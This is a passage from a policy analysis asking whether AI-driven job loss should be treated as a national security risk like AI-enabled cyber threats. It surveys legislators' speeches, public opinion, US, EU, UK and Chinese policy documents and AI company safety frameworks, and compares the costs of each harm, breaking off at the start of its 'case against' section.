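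Several newer projects use the vocabulary of social policy. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) presents its proposals as ways to support workers and strengthen "economic security", meaning the security of households. Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican speaker of the House, launched the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce in 2026. The commission describes its subject in terms of opportunity and the dignity of work. Raimondo also sits on SCSP's task force, which uses different language mostly because SCSP is concerned with competition with China.

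The America First Policy Institute disagrees. It sees AI itself as a security matter, but its proposed strategy does not mention jobs. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yusuf Mahmood writes that releases of new models "are now national security events", because the models can find thousands of software flaws and may soon help people make biological weapons. He wants a strategy to track what AI can do, keep America ahead, stop rivals from stealing or buying the technology, and prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

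Mahmood leaves out job loss but doesn't argue that it is unimportant. In a separate brief on the labour market, the institute concluded that AI's effect on total employment has probably been positive. If that is right, there is no overall job loss to call a security threat. The institute's position could therefore change if unemployment rose sharply. Frazier's position probably wouldn't change, because he already expects heavy losses and still wants labour statistics and income support.

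The table shows how the main speakers answer the three questions that the phrase "security risk" runs together.

| Speaker | Is the harm serious? | Does it endanger the state or public order? | Should security bodies handle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varga | Yes | Yes, through terrorism | Yes, counterterrorism agencies |
| Rubio | Yes | Yes, over time | Did not say |
| Warner | Yes | Expects social disruption, but does not say what it would do to the state | No, his bill uses the Department of Labor |
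| Amodei | Yes | Lists it beside the security threats | No, he prefers economic and tax policy |
| SCSP task force | Possibly, but not yet | Only through weaker social cohesion | No, it prefers the Department of Labor |
| Frazier | Yes | Makes no such claim | No, he prefers labour data and income support |
| America First Policy Institute | Probably not so far | Makes no such claim | Makes no such claim |

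### What members of parliament say

These speakers are few and all American. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, September 2026) covers a much wider sample of 1,514,950 speeches, made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include the United States, Britain, Germany, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya.

They first searched the speeches for words connected with AI and automation in each language, which produced 19,411 candidates. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then picked out the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work. It recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat to work, an opportunity, or both, and what the speaker wanted done. For example, if a speaker warned that AI would replace call-centre staff and asked for free retraining, the speech would count as a threat with training as the response. The model was not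 given the speaker's party. On 538 speeches that a person had also read, its classification of whether the speech concerned AI and work matched the person's 97.8% of the time. On 190 deliberately difficult speeches, agreement with a second reader was 85.8%.

Few parliamentary speeches connect AI with work, but the share is growing quickly, from about one in 520 in 2023 to about one in 175 in early 2026. The next table shows the themes in the speeches that described a threat, and the responses that speakers proposed across all the speeches.

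| | Theme | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Lost jobs and income | 53.1% |
| Threat | Control of workers through AI | 19.5% |
| Threat | Falling behind in the AI economy | 14.8% |
| Threat | Gaps in skills | 12.5% |
| Response | Investing in AI and helping people adopt it | 55.2% |
| Response | Regulating or restricting AI | 21.8% |
| Response | Training | 20.6% |
| Response | Compensating people who lose out | 2.3% |

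The categories do not include national security. The closest theme is the fear of falling behind, which resembles SCSP's argument more than Rubio's because the remedy is to adopt AI faster. National competitiveness was also the most common theme among speeches that described AI as an opportunity, at 37.8%.

The study can't show that nobody made the security argument. Chueri and Törnberg did not ask the model to look for it, so the model would probably have classified a warning that layoffs would lead to riots under lost jobs and income. However, they also had a program sort short summaries of the speeches into topics without fixed categories, and no topic about security or public order emerged. One probably would have if many members had raised the subject, though a rare theme could have been absorbed into a larger one. The study covers full sessions of lower houses and ends in April 2026,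 so it would not have included Rubio's warning to an upper-house committee in June.

The proposed responses also suggest that few members were worried about unrest. Income support seems to be one of the better protections against the crime and political anger that can follow job loss, yet compensation made up only 2.3% of the responses. Even calls for regulation were most often about copyright and protecting creative work. Safeguards against job loss made up 27.2% of the calls for regulation, or about 6% of all responses.

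The parties differ much more in what they say about AI and work than in how often they mention it. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view described AI as a threat to work. Among speeches from conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties, 80–86% described it as an opportunity and about a third as a threat. The radical right's position is surprising because exposure to automation has tended to increase its vote, but its members of parliament talk about national strength and competition instead. Parties in government were also somewhat more likely than opposition parties to see AI as an opportunity, so those in charge of the security services seem less inclined than their opponents to describe AI as a danger to jobs.

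### How the public compares the dangers

Surveys that cover several dangers are more useful here than polls about jobs alone. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) asked 2,000 Americans to rate the likelihood and importance of problems AI might cause, with each person given five chosen at random from a list of 13. The four rated highest were AI-assisted cyberattacks, surveillance, fake content online and threats to data privacy. Unemployment caused by technology was on the list but ranked lower.

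That survey took place in 2018, when few office workers had reason to fear for their jobs. The Pew Research Center asked again in 2024, for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By then, 56% of American adults were extremely or very concerned that AI would lead to job losses, and 66% were as concerned about people getting inaccurate information from it. Among AI experts, 70% had that level of concern about inaccurate information, but only 25% had it about job losses. The experts may have known more about the technology, but many of them also make a living from it and so had less to lose.

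In the 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans feared permanent job losses from AI, and 77% worried that somebody could use it to stir up political chaos. The second question was about deliberate misuse, such as faked videos of politicians, so the result does not show that people expect layoffs to cause disorder. None of these surveys asked who should deal with job loss.

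## Do security policies and AI safety rules cover job loss as they cover cyber threats?

Security policies and AI safety rules mostly do not cover job loss as they cover cyber threats. Governments and AI companies have written detailed rules on AI-assisted hacking, with tests, deadlines and agencies in charge, but the same documents usually leave out job loss. A few list both risks, though a document can do so and still require action on only one.

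President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security on 2 June 2026, the same day Marco Rubio told senators that AI's effect on white-collar work could destabilise societies. The order does not mention jobs that AI might replace.

### American security policy

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is almost entirely about hacking. It gave the defence and homeland security departments 30 days to act to protect government computers. It gave the Treasury the same time to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It also requires the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

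The order also created a way for the government to examine new models early. Agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Hacking ability is the only criterion, so a model that could do every accountant's job but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The only workers the order mentions are the cybersecurity specialists the government wants to hire.

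The order relied on cooperation even for cyber threats. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Trump had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. David Sacks, an adviser and former White House AI chief, then secured a voluntary scheme and a shorter testing period. The final text states that its testing section does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. In *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the law firm McDermott still considers the order a notable change because Trump's earlier AI orders mostly aimed to remove regulation.

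According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of frontier models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service says the June order treats AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". If software that replaces claims clerks fits either description, it is an asset, because it makes the economy more productive and is not an attack.

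The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) gives jobs a larger place. It calls economic security "fundamental to national security", by which it mostly means independence from foreign suppliers, but it also expresses a wish for "a gainfully employed citizenry". The chapter on Asia lists "job destruction and deindustrialization", along with unfair trade and industrial espionage, among the harms it says the United States must end.

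The strategy does not connect any of this with AI, which it discusses as a technology in which America must lead. Job loss therefore counts as a security concern when the work moves to a subsidised Chinese factory but not when American software takes it over, even though the worker loses the same income. The two are treated differently because a foreign government is behind the first kind of loss and Washington can respond with tariffs.

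Another passage in the strategy resembles the argument about lost skills, warning that complex systems, from infrastructure to national security, will stop working if the country destroys or discourages competence. But it attributes this danger to hiring that favours group membership over merit, not to automation.

The annual threat assessment by the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) has separate sections on AI and on cyber threats, and neither mentions job loss from AI. The AI section covers competition with China, the use of AI in war and the need for humans to keep control. The cyber section lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal groups as critical threats to American networks. It touches on employment where it describes North Korea placing its own IT workers in foreign companies under false identities.

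The assessment may omit job loss partly because it focuses on the most direct and serious threats over the next year. Most forecasts of heavy job loss are for later years, and an assessment of the next decade might include them. However, a distant danger can evidently qualify if it threatens government secrets. The intelligence agencies included quantum computers that could break today's encryption, although no country has built one and the timing is unclear.

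### Laws and bills on frontier models

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is among the first American laws on the safety of frontier models. It covers "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

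Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Even large-scale job loss falls outside the definition, because wages don't count as property under it and thousands of separate decisions by employers don't count as a single incident. The law may also exclude hacking in which a criminal directs the model at every step, because of its condition about human oversight.

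In the same month, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), the clearest attempt to put both dangers under one rule. The bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, which would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covers threats to critical infrastructure as well as "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

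A developer that refused to take part could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The duty to take part is the same whether the danger is to the power grid or to jobs. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Blumenthal likewise said the purpose was to check models for threats to "infrastructure, labor markets, and civil liberties".

Testing would probably work better for cyber threats than for job loss. The bill asks for testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and they could check whether a model can break into a copy of a power company's network. No similar test would show whether an insurer is going to dismiss its claims staff. Testers could measure how many of the staff's tasks the model can do, which is called AI exposure, but that doesn't predict job losses. The bill also joins civil liberties, competition and labour markets with "and",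 so a strict reader could argue that an incident has to damage all three.

The bill also would not let the government block a model because of its test results. A developer that had cooperated with the tests could still release it. The results would go into a plan, due to Congress within 360 days, that would have to assess whether the tested models threaten competition, "including in labor markets". The bill would therefore treat risks to jobs the same way as risks to infrastructure, mostly by researching them.

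The bill has been before the Senate for over a year. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on joint AI legislation. Stanciuc (2026) wrote the same day in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Hawley's safety bill and two rival AI bills had no timetable for a vote.

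A draft bill in the House of Representatives shows how easily job loss and cyber threats can be treated separately. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act. It covered cybersecurity, the workforce and catastrophic risks, among other things, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). It would have required companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

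Companies would have had to report the layoffs but not prevent them. Layoffs and AI safety stayed in the same draft for only about seven weeks. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Obernolte and Trahan took the part on frontier models out of the 269-page draft and introduced it alone on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The split suggests that the sponsors did not need the jobs provisions to make the safety rules work. It does not mean that they thought layoffs unimportant, since splitting a long draft is a normal way to get something passed.

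Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two stronger proposals have appeared. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm other people in unintended ways.

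Such powers probably would not cover job loss. When an employer replaces its bookkeepers with AI, the model does what the employer bought it to do, so a rule about unintended actions would not apply. A power to block "dangerous" models could apply only if the law defined danger to include economic harm. The SAFE AI draft might slow job loss as a side effect, though, because it would let the government limit how fast new models' abilities grow.

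### Britain, the European Union and China

The British government's National Risk Register is a public list of emergencies that could hit the country. Its 2025 edition has separate entries for cyberattacks on systems such as electricity, gas, health care, transport and telecommunications. It rates their likelihood and impact so that emergency services and businesses can prepare. It has no entry for mass unemployment, but it does have one for public disorder, so planners would prepare for riots over lost jobs much as they would for other riots.

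Unemployment is missing partly because the register is for sudden events. In July 2025 the government published a separate analysis of 26 "chronic risks", including AI, that gradually weaken the economy, communities or national security. A slow loss of office jobs would fit that description, but a chronic risk calls for years of policy rather than an emergency plan.

Britain's AI Security Institute has a remit closer to that of the American order. When the government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, it told the institute to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Job loss was not among the examples. The institute has no power over job loss, but it has supported research on the subject. It provided the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, which has a chapter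 on labour markets, and paid for a study of what companies disclose about AI, including its effects on their workforce.

Developers of the most capable AI models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The code requires them to assess each model for four "systemic risks": cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable and add safeguards if a model exceeds that level.

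Job loss is not one of the four systemic risks the code names. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include risks to "economic security". The code does not specify whether this means the security of households or of states, so a developer could just as easily exclude mass unemployment as include it.

The AI Act's employment rules are meant to prevent unfair treatment rather than job loss. The Act classes software as high-risk if it screens job applicants or helps decide whom to dismiss. These rules would cover a company that used AI to choose which accountants to lay off, but not one whose managers decided themselves to replace the whole accounts department with AI.

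China's official list of AI risks is the most explicit about job loss. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025 by the national cybersecurity standards committee, lists employment disruption as a risk. The framework warns that AI could reduce demand for traditional labour and lower the value of workers relative to capital, technology and data.

The Chinese framework comes from a security body and includes job loss, but it covers almost everything that could go wrong with AI, and the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Its inclusion of job loss is therefore weak evidence that the body treats job loss as a security problem. The framework separates flaws in the technology, dangers in its use, and "derivative" effects on society and the environment. It lists cyberattacks among the dangers in use, and employment among the derivative effects. The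 framework is guidance rather than law, so it does not legally bar Chinese companies from replacing their staff with AI.

### What AI companies test for

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes an emerging agreement among American states and other governments that developers of frontier models should adopt and publish safety frameworks. This gives more weight to the companies' own lists of risks, because a law may require a company to follow the framework it wrote.

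OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks cover cyber threats but not job loss. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches a set level of ability in any of these areas. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and models that might resist human control.

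OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, so job loss could qualify. If AI displaced the 15 million American workers in Goldman Sachs' forecast, and each lost the $95,000 that long-serving workers typically lose in good times, the total would be about $1.4 trillion over 20 years. But job loss would probably fail the last criterion, because it takes years and governments can compensate people for it.

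OpenAI uses its GDPval test to measure how well its models do people's jobs, and a high score is good for sales. The test is not part of the company's safety framework, and no score on it obliges OpenAI to hold a model back.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set formal thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but not for hacking, which the company said it would keep assessing. Anthropic still withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026 because of the model's ability to hack computers. A company can therefore act on a danger without setting a formal threshold for it. None of the three companies has publicly held back a model because of the jobs it might replace.

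The table compares the documents. The bills are not law.

| Document | Cyber threats | AI job loss | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Main subject | Absent | Deadlines for cyber defence, voluntary access to models |
| White House strategy, 2025 | Defence of networks | Absent, though it lists jobs lost to foreign trade | Priorities for government |
| U.S. Intelligence Community assessment, 2026 | Own section | Absent from the AI and cyber sections | Warning to policymakers |
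| California's SB 53 | Attacks without human oversight | Absent | Published plans, incident reports, fines |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (U.S. Senate) | Through threats to infrastructure | "Healthy labor markets" | Compulsory testing for both |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | If they make a model dangerous | Doubtful | Evaluations, power to block models |
| UK National Risk Register, 2025 | Several entries | No entry | Emergency planning |
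| UK AI Security Institute | Central to its remit | Supports research | Tests of models, advice |
| EU code of practice | One of four specified risks | Possibly under "economic security" | Assessment and safeguards |
| China's framework 2.0 | Risk in use | Derivative risk | Guidance |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, 2025 | Tracked | Absent | Safeguards above a set ability |
| Anthropic policy, 2025 | Assessed, no formal limit | Absent | Safeguards for other risks |

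### Where Amodei draws the line

Dario Amodei's June 2026 proposal is a useful case because he takes both job loss and cyber threats very seriously. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval because a badly designed one can kill many people. Under his proposal, a qualified outside body would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for the four risks that could justify blocking it: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could prevent or reverse the model's release. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

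He wants the law to guard against political favouritism in the use of this power, and he gives a practical reason for keeping safety rules narrow. Anthropic has found with its own policy that a fixed list of requirements can direct 95% of compliance work to things that turn out to matter very little, while omitting the biggest risks. A law is much harder to correct than a company's own policy.

Anthropic published a separate policy framework for job displacement, and Amodei proposes no test or threshold for job losses. He accepts that his economic remedies would make the economy somewhat less efficient, but they would not stop a company from selling a model. Governments and taxpayers would be mainly responsible for the remedies, while AI companies would have to follow the safety rules.

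The kind of harm explains this division better than the strength of the evidence does. Amodei argues that binding rules are now justified because the risks have become clear, with Mythos as his main example. But he would also regulate biological risks, which he expects "soon", and serious loss of control, which he thinks "may not be far behind", though neither danger has arrived yet. A model that does a bookkeeper's work well is working as intended, unlike one that helps someone make a biological weapon, and blocking that work would also take away its benefit.

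Automated research is an exception, because it means AI doing the work of highly paid researchers. It is on the list because of what the AI might then invent or how fast it might improve, not because researchers might lose their jobs. Company frameworks cover automated AI research for the same reasons, even though AI research might be one of the first professions that AI takes over.

### Two reports that list both dangers

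The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 is probably the most authoritative document with a chapter each on job loss and cyber threats. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope from the year before to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and the environment but keeping the labour market.

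Bengio and colleagues classify cyberattacks as "malicious use", along with biological weapons and criminal content. They place effects on the labour market under "systemic risks", along with the danger that people will rely on AI so much that they stop thinking for themselves. Somebody has to intend a cyberattack, but a systemic risk, by their definition, results from many people and firms using AI, even if none of them means any harm.

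According to a footnote in the international report, the EU uses "systemic" differently, for any risk of large-scale harm from a general-purpose model. The four systemic risks in the EU code include hacking but not job loss, whereas the report classes job loss as systemic but not hacking. Someone who reads that governments recognise job loss as a "systemic risk" of AI could therefore easily conclude that European developers have to guard against it. The report imposes no duties and makes no policy recommendations.

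Companies have to tell shareholders about their main risks, so their annual reports show which risks they see from AI. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to find passages about AI in 9,821 reports from 1,362 companies listed in Britain, then sort the risks into ten categories. A passage could fall into several categories. "Workforce impacts" covered displacement and skills gaps, "cybersecurity" covered AI-enabled attacks and fraud, and "national security" covered geopolitical destabilisation and threats to critical systems.

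| Share of annual reports that mention the AI risk | 2020 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 0.9% | 25.7% | 53.4% |
| Workforce impacts | 0.3% | 8.5% | 20.6% |
| National security | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.8% |

The figures for early 2026 come from only 339 reports and will change. Mentions of cybersecurity grew about as fast as mentions of workforce risks, and from a higher starting point, though Jaworski and Sutton describe the growth in workforce risks as exceptional. In 2025 companies were still three times as likely to mention AI as a cyber risk as they were to mention it as a workforce risk.

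About 41% of the 2025 reports mentioned some AI risk, but only 4.3% described a specific mechanism and what the company was doing about it. Companies also describe workforce risk in terms of their own needs. A bank that reports a "skills gap" is worried about finding people who can use AI, not about the clerks it no longer needs.

The study's authors chose to put cyber and workforce risks in separate categories, so the separation is not evidence that companies see them as unrelated. The finer labels are also unreliable. When Jaworski and Sutton compared the program's risk categories with a person's on 474 passages, the average overlap was only 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the totals limit how common the security framing can be. Even if every 2025 report that mentioned national security had done so because of job losses, fewer than a third of the reports that raised workforce risks would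 have made the connection.

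## Should AI job loss be treated as a national security matter, as cyber threats are?

On the evidence so far, AI job loss probably should not be treated as a national security matter. It could eventually hurt more people than hacking does, but security agencies specialise in dealing with enemies and sudden emergencies, and job loss usually involves neither.

National security analysts often use a simple formula, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies to AI:

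risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat means the people who might do harm, including their intentions and abilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence means the resulting damage. A criminal gang that attacks a hospital running old software scores highly on all three. An insurer that replaces its claims staff with AI to save money has no wish to harm the country, so the threat is zero. Because the formula multiplies the three factors, the risk is zero too. That result is absurd if thousands of people lose their incomes. An analyst who applied the formula to job loss would either miss the harm or have to treat employers as enemies.

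Governments plan for some emergencies that nobody causes, such as earthquakes, so the lack of an enemy doesn't rule out treating job loss as a security matter. But an earthquake does its damage in minutes and benefits almost nobody, whereas job loss usually takes much longer and benefits some people while harming others.

### How the two risks differ

The table compares a typical cyberattack with a typical case of AI job loss.

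| Feature | Cyberattack | AI job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A criminal group or hostile state | None, only an employer acting lawfully |
| Speed | Minutes to days | Months to years |
| Identifying an incident | A known victim and sometimes a suspect | Several possible causes, and often no event at all |
| Who gains | The attacker | Employers, customers and some other workers |
| Measurement | Victims' reports, tests of AI models | Surveys and payroll records |
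| Who can stop it | Software makers, network owners, police, intelligence agencies | Employers, though governments can soften the effects |

The presence of an adversary does not always distinguish cyber incidents from job loss. Computer systems can fail without one, as when faulty network equipment stopped departures across the United States in November 2026. An adversary could also cause job loss. If China subsidised an AI accounting service to drive American firms out of business, Washington would probably treat the lost jobs much as it treats factory jobs lost to subsidised imports.

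Cyber threats and job loss differ less in speed than they seem to, because much of the harm from cybercrime builds up gradually. Annual losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That looks more like a chronic social problem than a surprise attack. Job loss, on the other hand, could be sudden for some people. In its *Business Plan for America*, the Leadership Now Project, a group of American business leaders, expects change across the whole economy to take years, but points out that firms can adopt AI quickly and cheaply, which could disrupt single industries abruptly. A company could close all its call centres in a month. Even then, a government would have weeks to arrange help, while a hospital that loses its computers may have only minutes to respond.

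It is easier to establish that a cyberattack has happened than that AI has led to job losses. The FBI received more than 3,600 complaints in 2025 about ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays and is therefore hard to miss. The bureau also identified the ten most common variants, which accounted for 57% of the incidents. Finding out who launched an attack is harder and can take months. But an investigator with access to a hacked network can often work out what happened, whereas no investigator can identify the graduate a firm would have hired if it had not bought AI.

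Governments measure unemployment much better than they measure cybercrime. The survey behind the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) covers a scientifically chosen sample of about 60,000 households, so it includes people who would never contact a government office. The FBI counts only the cybercrimes people report to it. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America estimated that actual losses in 2025 were $148.2 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure.

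AI's share of the harm is uncertain for both cyber threats and job loss. The FBI links $893 million of the losses to AI, but a scam victim may not know whether AI wrote the messages, just as a rejected applicant may not know whether AI took the job. However, cyber experts can test a model's hacking ability before its release, while no such test predicts layoffs.

Cyber threats and job loss also differ greatly in who can prevent the harm. A software company can repair a flaw, police can arrest a gang, and an AI developer can withhold a dangerous model. The FBI estimates that one operation against cryptocurrency scams has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024. An intelligence agency has no comparable way to prevent job loss, because thousands of employers make the decisions separately and lawfully.

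Defence against hacking also depends heavily on private firms, though. The FBI's advice on ransomware is mostly for companies and includes keeping backups offline, removing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login. Following this advice protects the company as well as its customers, whereas a company that keeps staff it no longer needs bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to the staff and to public budgets. A government that wants companies to keep people on will therefore usually have to pay or compel them, and warnings from a security agency would achieve little.

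### A rough comparison of cost

A simple calculation gives some idea of how the two kinds of harm compare in size:

lifetime loss = annual pay × years of pay lost × number of workers displaced

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median full-time American worker earned $1,232 a week in the third quarter of 2026, or about $64,000 a year. The estimates by Davis and von Wachter imply the following losses over 20 years for 100,000 workers on median pay.

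| Conditions at the time of the layoff | Years of pay lost | Loss per worker | Loss for 100,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment below 6% | 1.4 | $90,000 | $9.0 billion |
| Average of all years studied | 1.71 | $110,000 | $11.0 billion |
| Unemployment above 8% | 2.8 | $179,000 | $17.9 billion |

All three totals are below the $20.9 billion in losses that victims of cybercrime reported in 2025. With unemployment as low as it is now, about 230,000 displaced workers would together lose that much. About 1.65 million would lose $148.2 billion, the Consumer Federation's estimate of what online crime now costs Americans each year. Goldman Sachs' forecast that AI could displace 15 million people over a decade implies 1.5 million a year. If both estimates are right, a year of AI displacement would cost workers about as much as a year of online crime costs Americans.

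These figures probably overstate the earnings a typical worker displaced by AI would lose. Davis and von Wachter studied men who had spent at least three years with an employer that then shrank by 30% or more. They point out that American employers laid off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011, and that many of these job losses, perhaps most, caused little hardship. People who move straight into another job may lose nothing.

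Earnings figures leave out other harms linked to job loss, including higher death rates. Davis and von Wachter cite research on men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, whose death rate rose by as much as 100% soon afterwards. If the lasting part of that increase continued for the rest of their lives, they would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier. Davis and von Wachter call this a very bad case, because the recession in Pennsylvania was unusually deep, but studies in Sweden and Norway also found higher death rates after job loss. The FBI's ransomware figures are also incomplete, because they usually leave out lost business, wages, staff time and repairs, and some victims don't report an amount.

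Even an accurate comparison of losses would not show which risk is a matter of national security. Fraud accounted for 85% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. The five crimes the bureau groups as "cyber threats", including data breaches and ransomware, accounted for about $518 million, or 2.5%. Ransomware accounted for $32 million and investment scams for $8.6 billion. Yet security officials worry more about ransomware, because it can stop a hospital or a power company from working. According to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026), organisations in all 16 sectors that the American government considers critical reported ransomware attacks in 2025.

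By the same reasoning, a small number of job losses could matter more to national security than a large number. If a power company dismissed the only 50 engineers who could run the network by hand, the lost earnings would be a few million dollars, but a city might be without electricity for longer after an attack. If 100,000 marketing assistants lost their jobs, it would cost them about $9 billion, but the country's essential services would continue.

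A fair comparison must also include what other people gain. Suppose AI does the work of 100,000 people on median pay, equally well and at a third of the cost. Employers would save about $4.3 billion a year. In a little over two years, their savings would equal what the displaced workers can expect to lose over 20 years in a good labour market. Competition would lead employers to pass some of the savings on to customers.

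The gains from automation are legitimate, unlike a thief's gains, which no government counts as a reason to allow theft. But the gains from automation don't automatically reach the people who lost their jobs, so the harm is real even when the country as a whole benefits. A government that prevented the layoffs would still give up those gains, while it gives up nothing comparable when it stops a ransomware attack.

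### The case for the label

The best argument for calling AI job loss a security matter is that governments may otherwise act too late. Sarma and colleagues note that better unemployment insurance, retraining and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years to pass into law and set up. The Leadership Now Project adds that existing American programmes are fragmented and mostly designed for temporary downturns, when people can expect their old kind of work to come back. If politicians wait for proof of heavy job losses, the first people to lose their jobs will get little help. A warning about national security might make politicians start sooner.

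Urgency can produce bad policy, and a false alarm makes the next one easier to ignore. Unemployment has fallen over the past year. A government that had declared an emergency over AI job losses at the start of 2026 would now have trouble explaining why, and it might find less support if heavy losses came in 2029.

The national security label could also attract money and votes from both parties. In 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages. Supporters had sought federal spending on education for years, and the word "defense" helped them win over sceptics. A "national defence retraining act" might win similar support for helping workers who lose their jobs to AI.

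It isn't clear that AI job loss needs the help of a security label today. CSIS's *Between Acceleration and P(Doom)* describes the question of who captures the gains from AI as central to a national debate that already crosses party lines. Senator Mark Kelly said at Brookings that his AI plan, which includes more training for workers, had bipartisan support. He would raise money from AI companies and other businesses that benefit from AI, mainly to expand the electricity grid. His argument is about fairness and doesn't depend on a threat. He thinks households shouldn't pay for infrastructure that makes those businesses rich.

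Kelly also admitted that it was hard to get anything through the Senate. Supporters of the security label could reply that general agreement achieves little without a law, and that security bills often advance when others don't. This is a reasonable point about American politics, but it would apply equally to any other cause that struggles in Congress.

Another argument is that a small chance of a disaster can matter more than a likely but modest loss. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI will displace 10 million people during a deep recession. If each lost 2.8 years' pay, the total would be about $1.8 trillion. The expected loss would be about $90 billion, ten times the loss from 100,000 layoffs in good times. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even though experts disagree on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to plan for advanced AI in the same way.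 RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* starts from a similar premise, that nobody can know exactly how AI will develop or how it will change national security.

This is a strong reason to prepare, but economic officials also plan for rare disasters. Central banks regularly test whether large banks could survive a severe recession, and they don't have to call a recession an attack to do so. Sarma and colleagues also warn that people can use catastrophic possibilities to justify almost any spending on precautions. The 5% in the example is invented, and changing it to 0.5% would cut the expected loss to $9 billion.

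Sarma and colleagues argue that a policy which promotes the most advanced AI but neglects the labour market could erode the domestic coalition for American leadership in AI. Workers who expect only losses have little reason to accept data centres near their homes or to vote for politicians who support building them. Helping workers would then contribute to national security by keeping AI politically acceptable. This argument may appeal more to people who care mainly about competition with China.

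There is probably some truth in this, given how unpopular data centres have become, but it is an unreliable reason to help people. If an advertising campaign would win as much public support as wage insurance and cost less, a government that cared only about AI leadership would choose the advertising. The argument also offers little to workers in a country with no leading AI companies, who could lose their jobs just as easily.

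### The case against

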